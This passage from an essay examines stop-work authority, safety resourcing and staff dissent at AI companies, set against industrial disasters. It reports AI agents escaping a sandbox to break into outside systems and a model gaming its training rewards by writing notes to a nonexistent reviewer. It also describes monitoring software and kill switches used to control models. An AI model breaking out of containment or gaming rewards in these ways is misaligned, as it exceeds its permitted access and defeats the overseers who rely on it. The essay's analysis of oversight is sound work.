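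How well the cord works also depends on how quickly the team leader comes. If she took 20 minutes, nearly every pull would stop the line, managers would start asking who had pulled, and workers would let loose bolts through and hope an inspector found them. Toyota avoids this by paying for team leaders who are free to walk over, which costs far more than the cord itself.

Most faults on a car assembly line are also easy to see and quick to fix. An evaluator at an AI company who can't explain an odd test result may need two weeks and a good deal of computing power to investigate it, and no team leader can give her an immediate answer.

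### Stop-work authority

Oil and gas companies commonly give everyone on a site, including contractors, the right to halt a task they believe is unsafe. In 2013 the American offshore regulator issued rules that made this a legal requirement. Under the rules, anyone may stop work or refuse a task that creates an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and whoever hears the call must comply immediately. A person the operator has named in advance as having "ultimate work authority" decides when it is safe to restart, and that decision has to be recorded in writing.

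It is sensible to make someone else responsible for restarting the work, because a nervous new worker can then stop the job without also having to know how to make it safe. If she is wrong, the crew may lose only half an hour.

But she is taking a bigger step than the Toyota worker, because she stops the work herself, at once. She also has to believe that the danger is imminent, which is much harder when all she has is a pressure reading that doesn't make sense than when a crane is swinging a load over somebody's head.

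### Deepwater Horizon

By 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had already been told that anyone could stop an unsafe job. Both BP, which owned most of the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, had told them this. On 20 April the well blew out. The explosion killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

That afternoon the crew had been checking whether the cement at the bottom of the well would keep oil and gas out. They repeatedly released the pressure in the drill pipe to see whether it would stay at zero, but it rose each time, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch, which suggested a leak. A second, narrower pipe into the same well showed no pressure and no flow. An experienced member of the crew said heavy fluid higher up was causing a "bladder effect" that explained the difference. BP's supervisors on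 the rig accepted the second reading. The crew carried on, and the rig exploded about two hours later.

The presidential commission on the disaster reported that every industry expert it met dismissed the bladder effect as fiction. Federal investigators separately listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause.

Fear of reprisals doesn't explain much about the pressure test, because the people on the rig discussed the strange readings openly and repeated the test. Fear was still a concern. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, 46% thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, which is a bad result. But by the end of the test the people on the rig had convinced themselves that the well was safe, so they had no reason to use a right to stop unsafe work.

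They also had no agreed definition of a failed test. According to the commission, neither company had a standard procedure for interpreting the test, and the regulator didn't require one. The well was nearly six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget, and each further day cost about $1 million. The commission couldn't show that cost concerns had determined any particular decision, but it noted that many of the risky choices had saved time.

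A narrower rule would probably have helped more than another reminder that anyone could stop the job. Under such a rule, if two readings that should match don't, the test has failed, and work stops until someone ashore who isn't responsible for the schedule can explain the difference. The person ashore might also have believed in the bladder effect, but the crew would at least have had to convince someone outside the crew.

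### Who can halt work at AI companies

OpenAI has a rule for its training runs and evaluations that looks quite like Toyota's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors models while they work and pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

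Work therefore stops by default if nobody can explain the alarm, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to prove that it was unsafe. But OpenAI describes the 30-minute limit only for software alerts, so an evaluator who raises a concern herself can't count on it. Three teams also share the duty to pause work, and each may wait for another to act.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a faster way to stop a research job. A central service called Control Room gives each job an identity number, which the software running the model checks before producing any output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model stops responding to a job within 35 seconds of a stop order. If Control Room fails, every job loses access to the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says that either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop.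 It isn't clear whether a researcher could stop another team's job, or who could restart it over her objection. According to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the system or how many of the alarms were false.

Nobody below the top has that kind of power over a launch. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now rewriting, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, lists "employee escalation" as a way to detect incidents but keeps the same process for deployment decisions.

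The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations (Fortune, 2025). The directors therefore have good grounds to stop a launch, if someone tells them about a problem in time.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the advisory group. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, though seven outside experts did the grading. The proposal seems right in principle, but it wouldn't achieve much unless the board also chose the group's members, because OpenAI's leaders appoint them for a year at a time. A member who vetoed a launch in March could be dropped the following January.

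At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves launches, and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors. In April the Trust gained the power to ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic presents these as powers of scrutiny, which differ from the power to stop a launch. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, but in its summary of the policy's changes it doesn't say who could order a pause.

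Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a model that had reached a danger threshold could go on general release only if the appropriate corporate governance body approved. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives, so an evaluator at the company would not know from the public documents whom to call.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Companies can still pause without such a pledge, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did that summer, but employees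 who want a pause no longer have that promise to cite.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattacks escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly left open to the internet.

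Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes two interruptions earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the restart of the company's largest training run. Another halt followed in September, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, gives OpenAI's figure for how long it lasted.

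| What stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: part of the training of Mythos Preview, which it undid (February) | The model was earning rewards without doing the tasks properly | Three days of training discarded |
| Anthropic: changes to its reinforcement learning tasks (April) | New tasks were arriving faster than the company could check them, and some runs had trained on the model's reasoning by accident | About a month |
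| Anthropic: cyberattack tests of unreleased models | The three incidents it reported in July | "Briefly" for internal tests, not stated for outside ones |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | The same incidents | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |
| OpenAI: research jobs in which its leading models could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | Varied by job |
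| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The break-in, and signs that its Astra model might be able to attack well-protected systems unaided | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days |

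None of these accounts names the person who decided on a pause, or shows that an employee's concern caused one. The companies point to incidents, test results and monitoring software. Software flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person started looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

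Staff may still have played a part. In February somebody at Anthropic must have noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and persuaded somebody else that this was worth three days of training. In April Anthropic's security team directed an effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research. Of all the accounts, this one comes closest to showing employees interrupting work on their own judgement, but it leaves out who raised the alarm and who had to agree.

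An engineer at either company may also have argued for a pause on the first day but not been mentioned in a blog post because she was too junior. If so, the company could easily give colleagues who think speaking up is futile a reason to reconsider by saying, with her permission and without naming her, that a member of staff had asked for the pause.

The pauses show that these companies can stop expensive work without stopping everything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued during the summer. OpenAI said the stricter security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

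### False alarms and missed dangers

A company that never has a false alarm is almost certainly missing real dangers, so it is more useful to ask how many false alarms it can afford. Suppose, using invented figures, that a training run uses 100,000 chips, each costing $2 an hour whether or not it is working. An evaluator sees something odd and thinks there is a 2% chance that continuing the run will lead to $1 billion of harm, which stopping would prevent.

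| | Two-hour hold | Two-week pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of idle chips | $400,000 | About $67 million |
| Expected harm avoided | $20 million | $20 million |
| Chance of danger needed to justify the cost | 1 in 2,500 | About 1 in 15 |

The same evidence easily justifies the hold but not the pause. If the evaluator's colleagues held the run 100 times on evidence like this, about 98 of the holds would be false alarms, costing $39 million in total, and the other two would prevent $2 billion of harm.

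This assumes that reviewers can recognise the danger in two hours. If they would miss it half the time, stopping is justified when the chance of danger is above 1 in 1,250, and the evaluator's estimate of 2% is still far higher. The cost estimate may also be too high, since other jobs could use some of the chips during the pause.

Reviewers are likely to lose attention before the money runs out. If 2% of holds involve a real danger, they have about an even chance of getting through 34 holds without encountering one, and they may well look at the 35th less carefully. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which kept the tasks in use for too long. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A company could also plant a few faults to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do by projecting images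 of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

Toyota has less of this problem because most pulls of the cord reveal something worth fixing, even if only a worn tool. An AI company could get closer to this by inviting staff to pause a job for a broken test or a missing log as well as for a possible catastrophe. Reviewers would then usually find something to fix.

Anthropic also had a recent danger that nobody stopped in time. In a later account of its July incidents, the company said its audits before release had not shown that the models could misbehave so severely.

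### A short hold

A training run is in one respect easier to stop than drilling an oil well. Stopping drilling at the wrong moment can be dangerous, whereas engineers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so if they halt a run, they normally lose only the work done since the last copy and the time spent waiting.

An unlimited right for every employee to halt a run would still be unworkable. If 500 people each used it once a year, two-hour halts would take up about six weeks in total, and halts that lasted until managers finished a two-week review would add up to 19 years. Someone with a grudge could also halt a colleague's run.

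Many of the dangers in training also develop slowly. A model that is learning to cheat gets a little worse each day, so an engineer who noticed on Tuesday would struggle to say why the danger had become imminent by Thursday. A rule written for drilling rigs doesn't make it obvious when she should act. She needs someone to look at the problem with her and perhaps agree to throw away some of the training.

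A short hold with a rapid review would suit her better:

1. Anyone working on a training run or an evaluation can hold it for two hours by giving a one-sentence reason. She doesn't need proof.
2. Two reviewers on call, at least one of them from outside the project, join her within 15 minutes.
3. If they can explain what she saw, they release the job and write down why.
4. If they can't, it stays stopped until a named senior person who isn't responsible for the schedule restarts it in writing.
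5. She can't hold the same job again for the same reason unless a colleague joins her.

The fourth step keeps people from accepting an unexplained reading as a pass because they are tired, as may have happened on the rig. The fifth keeps one person from stopping a run indefinitely. The senior person can still overrule her but has to sign for the decision, and the board's safety committee should see those signatures.

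The hold would not suit every case. Anyone who sees a model attacking an outside computer should cut it off immediately and argue afterwards, and nobody should count the stop against them. If a launch is nine days away, the evaluator has time to write down her objection and get a proper answer. On the morning of the launch there isn't time for that, so a half-day hold might be reasonable if she has found something new.

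The people who test models for AI companies need the same power. When outside evaluators run cyberattack tests on Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, the company now asks them to monitor the tests continuously and end any run in which the model goes beyond its permitted targets. In a nonprofit with twelve staff, the person watching at midnight may be the most junior, so the founder should tell her beforehand that she can switch the model off without ringing him first.

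## Asking for time, staff and computing power

Pausing a training run for two hours doesn't require a budget, but a team that needs another month, three more engineers or a thousand more chips is asking a manager to take them from somebody else, often from people preparing a product launch.

The team with ten days to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is in this position. When its leader says the job takes six weeks, she is also telling her manager that nobody will know by launch day whether the model is dangerous in several of the ways the team planned to check. This is as much a safety warning as a report of a strange test result, and it comes before anything has gone wrong.

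### How a request gets lost

When a team leader asks for resources to run tests, her manager sees it as a budget request, and he may get others the same week from the people who serve customers, the people training the next model and the sales team. Many of them can give a revenue figure for what they want. The team leader can't say what her tests will find, because she has to run them to find out.

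If the manager refuses the team leader's request for six weeks, the team does what it can in ten days and writes up the results. The launch file then lists only the tests the team ran, so the vice-president who approves the launch won't learn from it that anyone asked for more time. If the leader never asks, because she is afraid of making her team look slow, even her manager won't know that the team needed longer.

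The reporting policies described earlier don't deal with this well. At OpenAI she could report the refusal as an AI safety concern, but the reviewers would mainly ask whether the right person had made an informed decision. For a budget request, that person is the budget holder. At Anthropic she would have to argue that the shortage breached the safety framework. California's SB 53 may protect her if she has good reason to think the shortage creates a catastrophic danger, but few people see a staffing request that way before an accident.

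### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for AI safety on 5 July 2023. It was starting a team called Superalignment, under its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating to this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

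Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

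Several sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. They said he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the shortage dated from the team's first days. If the first group is right, then although OpenAI had publicly committed to the team's allocation, it depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues.

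Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that his team had been "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time until they reached a "breaking point", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Outsiders learned about the ten months of refused requests only because people left and talked to reporters.

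Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and needed to keep improving their safety work to match the stakes. They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on controlling future ones. They may have been right about which research was more useful, and a company can reasonably refuse one safety team's request so that it can fund another team. But they could have told the team this when they refused, and told the public that the plan had changed.

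The evidence comes mostly from one side. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity, and OpenAI didn't answer his questions. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI has never conceded that it broke the promise. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024), senators asked whether the company would honour its commitment to spend "20 percent of its computing resources" on safety research. Their letter omitted the words "secured to date", which limited the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. The company said it would keep its promise over multiple years. Altman then wrote that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says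 Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year. The South China Morning Post's headline gave the figure only as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the company had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and the number then doubled every year. A chip-year is one chip working for a year.

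| What "20%" means | Chip-years in year one | Chip-years over four years | Share of all the company's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips, every year | 20,000 | 80,000 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 chips, every year | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| 1%, 1%, 2%, then 16% of the 2023 chips | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| 20% of whatever the company has, every year | 20,000 | 300,000 | 20% |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise gives 15 times as much computing power as the least generous. Depending on the reading, a team that received 1,000 chip-years in the first year got either exactly what OpenAI had promised or a twentieth of it. OpenAI can also say that the four years don't end until July 2027.

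The company and its critics also disagree about whose work counts towards the promise of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* partly supports Altman, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also said the computing power was for "superintelligence alignment", and that the new team's work came on top of existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer. OpenAI is therefore right that it never promised all of this computing power to one team, but it did promise it for superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than "safety efforts across the entire company".

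A company could fill that broader category without funding any long-term research. Monitoring its models, for example, is useful safety work but isn't what Leike's team was asking for. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If half of the 100,000 chips ran monitored models, monitoring would take another 10,000 chips, half of the most generous first-year figure in the table.

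OpenAI's monitoring estimate does state what the 20% is a share of. A pledge that staff could check would also need to specify the team, the period, the hardware and the person who keeps count. It could read, "From July to June the Superalignment team may use 5,000 of our newest chips, and the head of internal audit will tell the board each quarter how many it used." Companies may prefer percentages partly because they make better headlines.

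### Texas City

Nobody has traced an accident to the computing power that Superalignment didn't get, but investigators did link budget cuts to a disaster at BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit that made components for petrol overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid shot straight into the air from an old vent stack, and the vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

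The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, spent two years on the case. After merging with the refinery's previous owner, BP had told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. At Texas City, one control-room operator now ran three units, work that two operators had shared. The training department shrank from 28 people to eight. By the day of the explosion, the operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The two owners had also passed up several chances to replace the vent stack with a flare, which burns escaping gas safely.

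Managers were warned repeatedly. An internal review in 2002 found that people at the refinery accepted cuts without challenging them, even cuts that made the plant less sound. In late 2004 the refinery's manager told senior executives that it wasn't a safe place to work, and a safety plan for 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, BP's executives had asked refineries to look for another 25% in savings.

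BP denied that cost-cutting had caused the explosion and pointed out that its maintenance spending had been rising. The investigators answered that much of the increase had gone on environmental rules and on repairs after breakdowns. BP was partly right, since no single cut caused the accident. The tower's instruments were faulty and the crew skipped start-up steps, so a second operator might have missed the rising liquid too. But the investigators argued that the cuts had weakened several defences at once. Each manager who gave up a post or a training course could think that the other defences were still in place.

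A growing AI company can be short of staff even as its safety budget rises. If it doubles the number of people who check its training tasks while the number of tasks quadruples, each task gets half the attention. A similar shortage led Anthropic to freeze changes to its training tasks for a month in April 2026. During the freeze, the company flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use.

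### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down because the sensor gave a false reading. After an 18-month investigation, a committee of the US House of Representatives named cost and schedule pressure as one of the main problems in the programme. Boeing was racing to match a rival Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room.

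The pressure extended to engineers who checked Boeing's designs on behalf of the regulator, the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These engineers were supposed to act independently of Boeing's commercial interests, but Boeing employed them and set their deadlines.

Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the cockpit systems, and his colleagues asked for a backup system that could detect false airspeed readings and might also have caught a faulty sensor like the ones in the crashes. Such requests are rarely recorded, but Ewbank described this one in an ethics complaint in 2019, after both crashes. He said managers had rejected the system more than once because of its cost and because pilots might need extra training. He acknowledged that nobody could be certain it would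 have prevented the crashes.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager in Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff were making mistakes as they tried to catch up with the schedule. He recommended stopping the production line, but Boeing kept it running. By Pierson's account, when he told the programme's head that the armed forces would have stopped for problems like these, the head replied that the armed forces didn't have to make a profit. The crash investigators blamed the design, not the factory, so Pierson's warning is poor evidence about what caused the crashes, but better evidence of how a company treats a request for time.

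### Testing time and staff at AI companies since 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, when they used to get months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may explain the shorter testing time, but outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from automation and how much from dropping tests.

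Two OpenAI employees asked for more caution in 2026, before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that they emailed top executives to say the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible to keep the release on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards. The reporters saw the messages, which makes this account stronger than most anonymous ones.

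More monitoring might not have stopped the break-in, but by August OpenAI required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which its most capable models used software tools. Experts estimated that the company spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the hack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nobody has published an estimate of how much the changes the two employees wanted in the spring would have cost.

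David Robinson, who ran the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for product releases, left the company that autumn. He thought it rushed from one launch to the next and couldn't take enough care over safety, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026). He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup. This is one man's opinion, but few people were better placed to see what the reports lacked at launch.

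Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy for a security effort that it began in April, before the July incidents. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could go back to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

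Those criteria are worth copying. A manager who lends ten engineers "for the quarter" will want them back when it ends, whether or not they have finished. But the effort overlooked Anthropic's own evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran, where the July incidents happened. A large transfer of staff helps only with problems the people directing it already know about, so the company still needs to hear from the teams it left out.

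After its own incident, OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its new, more secure systems, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Such priority can help a team as much as a bigger budget, and it delays other work but doesn't require the company to buy anything.

Staff can find it hard to know whom to ask. In an interview reported in Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026), Brockman called dividing up computing power the hardest problem at OpenAI, and said he left most research decisions to two colleagues. Frenkel and colleagues report that Brockman and the head of information security made many of the daily security decisions. A team that needs both chips and a security fix may therefore have to persuade two sets of people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of the company's safety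 goals depend on cooperation between people in different departments with different bosses. Any of those bosses could delay the work without refusing it.

### Rules for asking and refusing

A company could handle these requests much better with four fairly simple rules. The obvious objection is that every team will call its needs a safety matter. A team that wants faster servers will say that slow ones are dangerous, and may partly believe it. Some of the rules work better than others when teams do this.

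**Teams should put requests in writing and state the risk of refusing them.** The leader of the biological weapons team could write: "We need four more weeks and 300 chips. Without them we can test whether the model gives dangerous instructions, but not whether it can help someone whose first attempt has failed. We would be launching without knowing that." The server team would struggle to write an equivalent of that last sentence. Managers can also check such claims later, and a team that keeps predicting gaps that never appear will lose credibility. The rule is hard on people who have an early worry but can't yet say what they would miss if refused. They need a small pool of time and chips they can use without making a case.

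**Each request should have one named person who must answer it by a set date.** If a launch is ten days away, that person should have two days to reply before the request goes to their manager. A team gains little by exaggerating, because the rule entitles it only to an answer. But answering takes up managers' time, 20 hours a quarter if 40 requests arrive and each takes half an hour.

**Companies should record refused requests and show them to the board.** Directors shouldn't allocate chips, but a list of refusals could help them notice that a company had refused the same team four times, always because of the launch date. In Texas City, a list like this might have put the lost operator, the smaller training department and the old vent stack on one page. Some teams would file weak requests just to have a refusal on record, so directors should also see how many requests each team made and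 what happened to the rest. The greater danger is that managers will pressure people to withdraw requests, so the list should include withdrawals too.

Company lawyers will dislike the list because a written refusal could look terrible in court after an accident. This is a real drawback, and it would probably make some managers too cautious. But a record helps managers who refused for a good reason, and those who are unwilling to sign a refusal may have realised that their reason is poor.

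**Companies should reserve part of the budget for the safety team in advance.** The team decides how to use it, and the head of product can't take it back mid-quarter, so the team doesn't have to argue for resources each time. This rule is the most open to abuse, because everyone will want to be in the protected group. OpenAI's experience suggests reserving money and chips for named teams and projects, because a company can later spend resources reserved for "safety" on almost anything.

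The amount also has to grow with the company. A team that gets 5% of the chips the company owned in 2023 will have only about 0.6% of the company's chips after the total has doubled three times. To avoid waste, the team could lend out chips it isn't using, provided it can have them back within a day. Managers shouldn't treat the protected amount as a maximum, or they will refuse urgent requests because the safety team has already had its share.

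Nobody knows the right size for such a budget. OpenAI didn't explain why the problem needed 20% of its computing power. Anthropic's exit criteria suggest a better way to decide, which is to list what has to be true before a launch and then work out how many people and chips that takes.

A nonprofit with twelve staff may have no spare money to set aside. The founder can still ask the funder for more, and attach the junior researcher's half-page note instead of summarising it in more positive terms. If the funder refuses, the team can publish its evaluation with a sentence on what it didn't have time to test. Frontier AI companies could do the same in their own safety reports.

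## Collective and public criticism by staff

A manager who refuses a team more testing time can blame the complaint on one anxious team leader. That is harder to do when 400 staff sign a letter about it. The signatories also gain some protection, because she can hardly fire them all, and she learns how widely staff share the view.

### What changes when a group complains

Open letters also show signatories who else shares their view. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", because they believed US officials were pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that this pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

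In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a group's behaviour can depend on whether its members see others act first. In a version of his model, 100 employees all think a launch is unsafe. One will sign a letter before anyone else does, the next will sign once it has one name, the next once it has two, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99. All 100 sign. But if the second person also needs to see two names, the letter stops at one signature. Management concludes that only one employee is unhappy, although all 100 still think the launch is unsafe and 99 of them are as willing to sign as before. An organiser can avoid this by collecting names in confidence and publishing them only when there are, say, 50.

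A thousand people can agree only on a fairly general text. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticised the Right to Warn letter for its lack of detail. Public criticism also makes it harder for the company and the signatories to change their positions, because they can't do so quietly. Drafts can also leak. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of passing a confidential draft to a reporter, the risk of a leak is 1% for a group of ten and 63% for a group of 1,000.

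### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Eventually, 394 OpenAI employees signed (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

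The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the work of building better ones. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. Some headlines, including ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented this as a call for the slowdown itself. An engineer could sign because she wanted to stop at once or because she thought the world might need to in five years, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people held each view.

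OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi. The company said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Sam Altman said much the same on a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

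The government did less than the signatories had asked. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes an accord that the White House published on 29 September. The six companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, outside assessments and regular meetings on safety standards. The meetings may matter most, because companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of doing so.

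According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, one of the OpenAI signatories, guessed that 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies had signed the letter. If she was right and they meant what they signed, at least that share of staff supported it. The true share could be anywhere from that to nearly everyone, since people who didn't sign may have disagreed or may never have seen the letter. Fear probably deterred fewer people than usual because some of the bosses had signed, but a few people may have signed to please them, which makes each signature weaker evidence of support.

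### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on social media. In posts blunter than the July letter, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

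Many of his colleagues had been saying similar things in private. "Jacob took the group chat public," one wrote in messages quoted by The Irish Times. Two of them supported him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also posted warnings. These posts are better evidence than the group chat because the people who wrote them are named and had something to lose.

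Two days after Coxon's announcement, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, introduced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked people thinking of leaving to consider what leverage they would have if they stayed.

The chief executives responded within days. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's.

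Pachocki had argued for voluntary slowdowns in a blog post just before the resignation, and Altman had raised the possibility in July, so Coxon probably led the executives to say sooner what they were already close to saying. He did not get them to promise a specific pause by a specific date.

Coxon and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then took their criticism to the New York City Council. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 5 October, the council's speaker asked company representatives to quantify the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's representative replied that she didn't know, and that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. The speaker called the answer "flippant at best", which an employee asking the same question at a staff meeting could hardly have said to an executive. The council is also considering a proposal to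 give whistleblowers part of the fines on AI companies that break the law, which would partly replace lost equity.

### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

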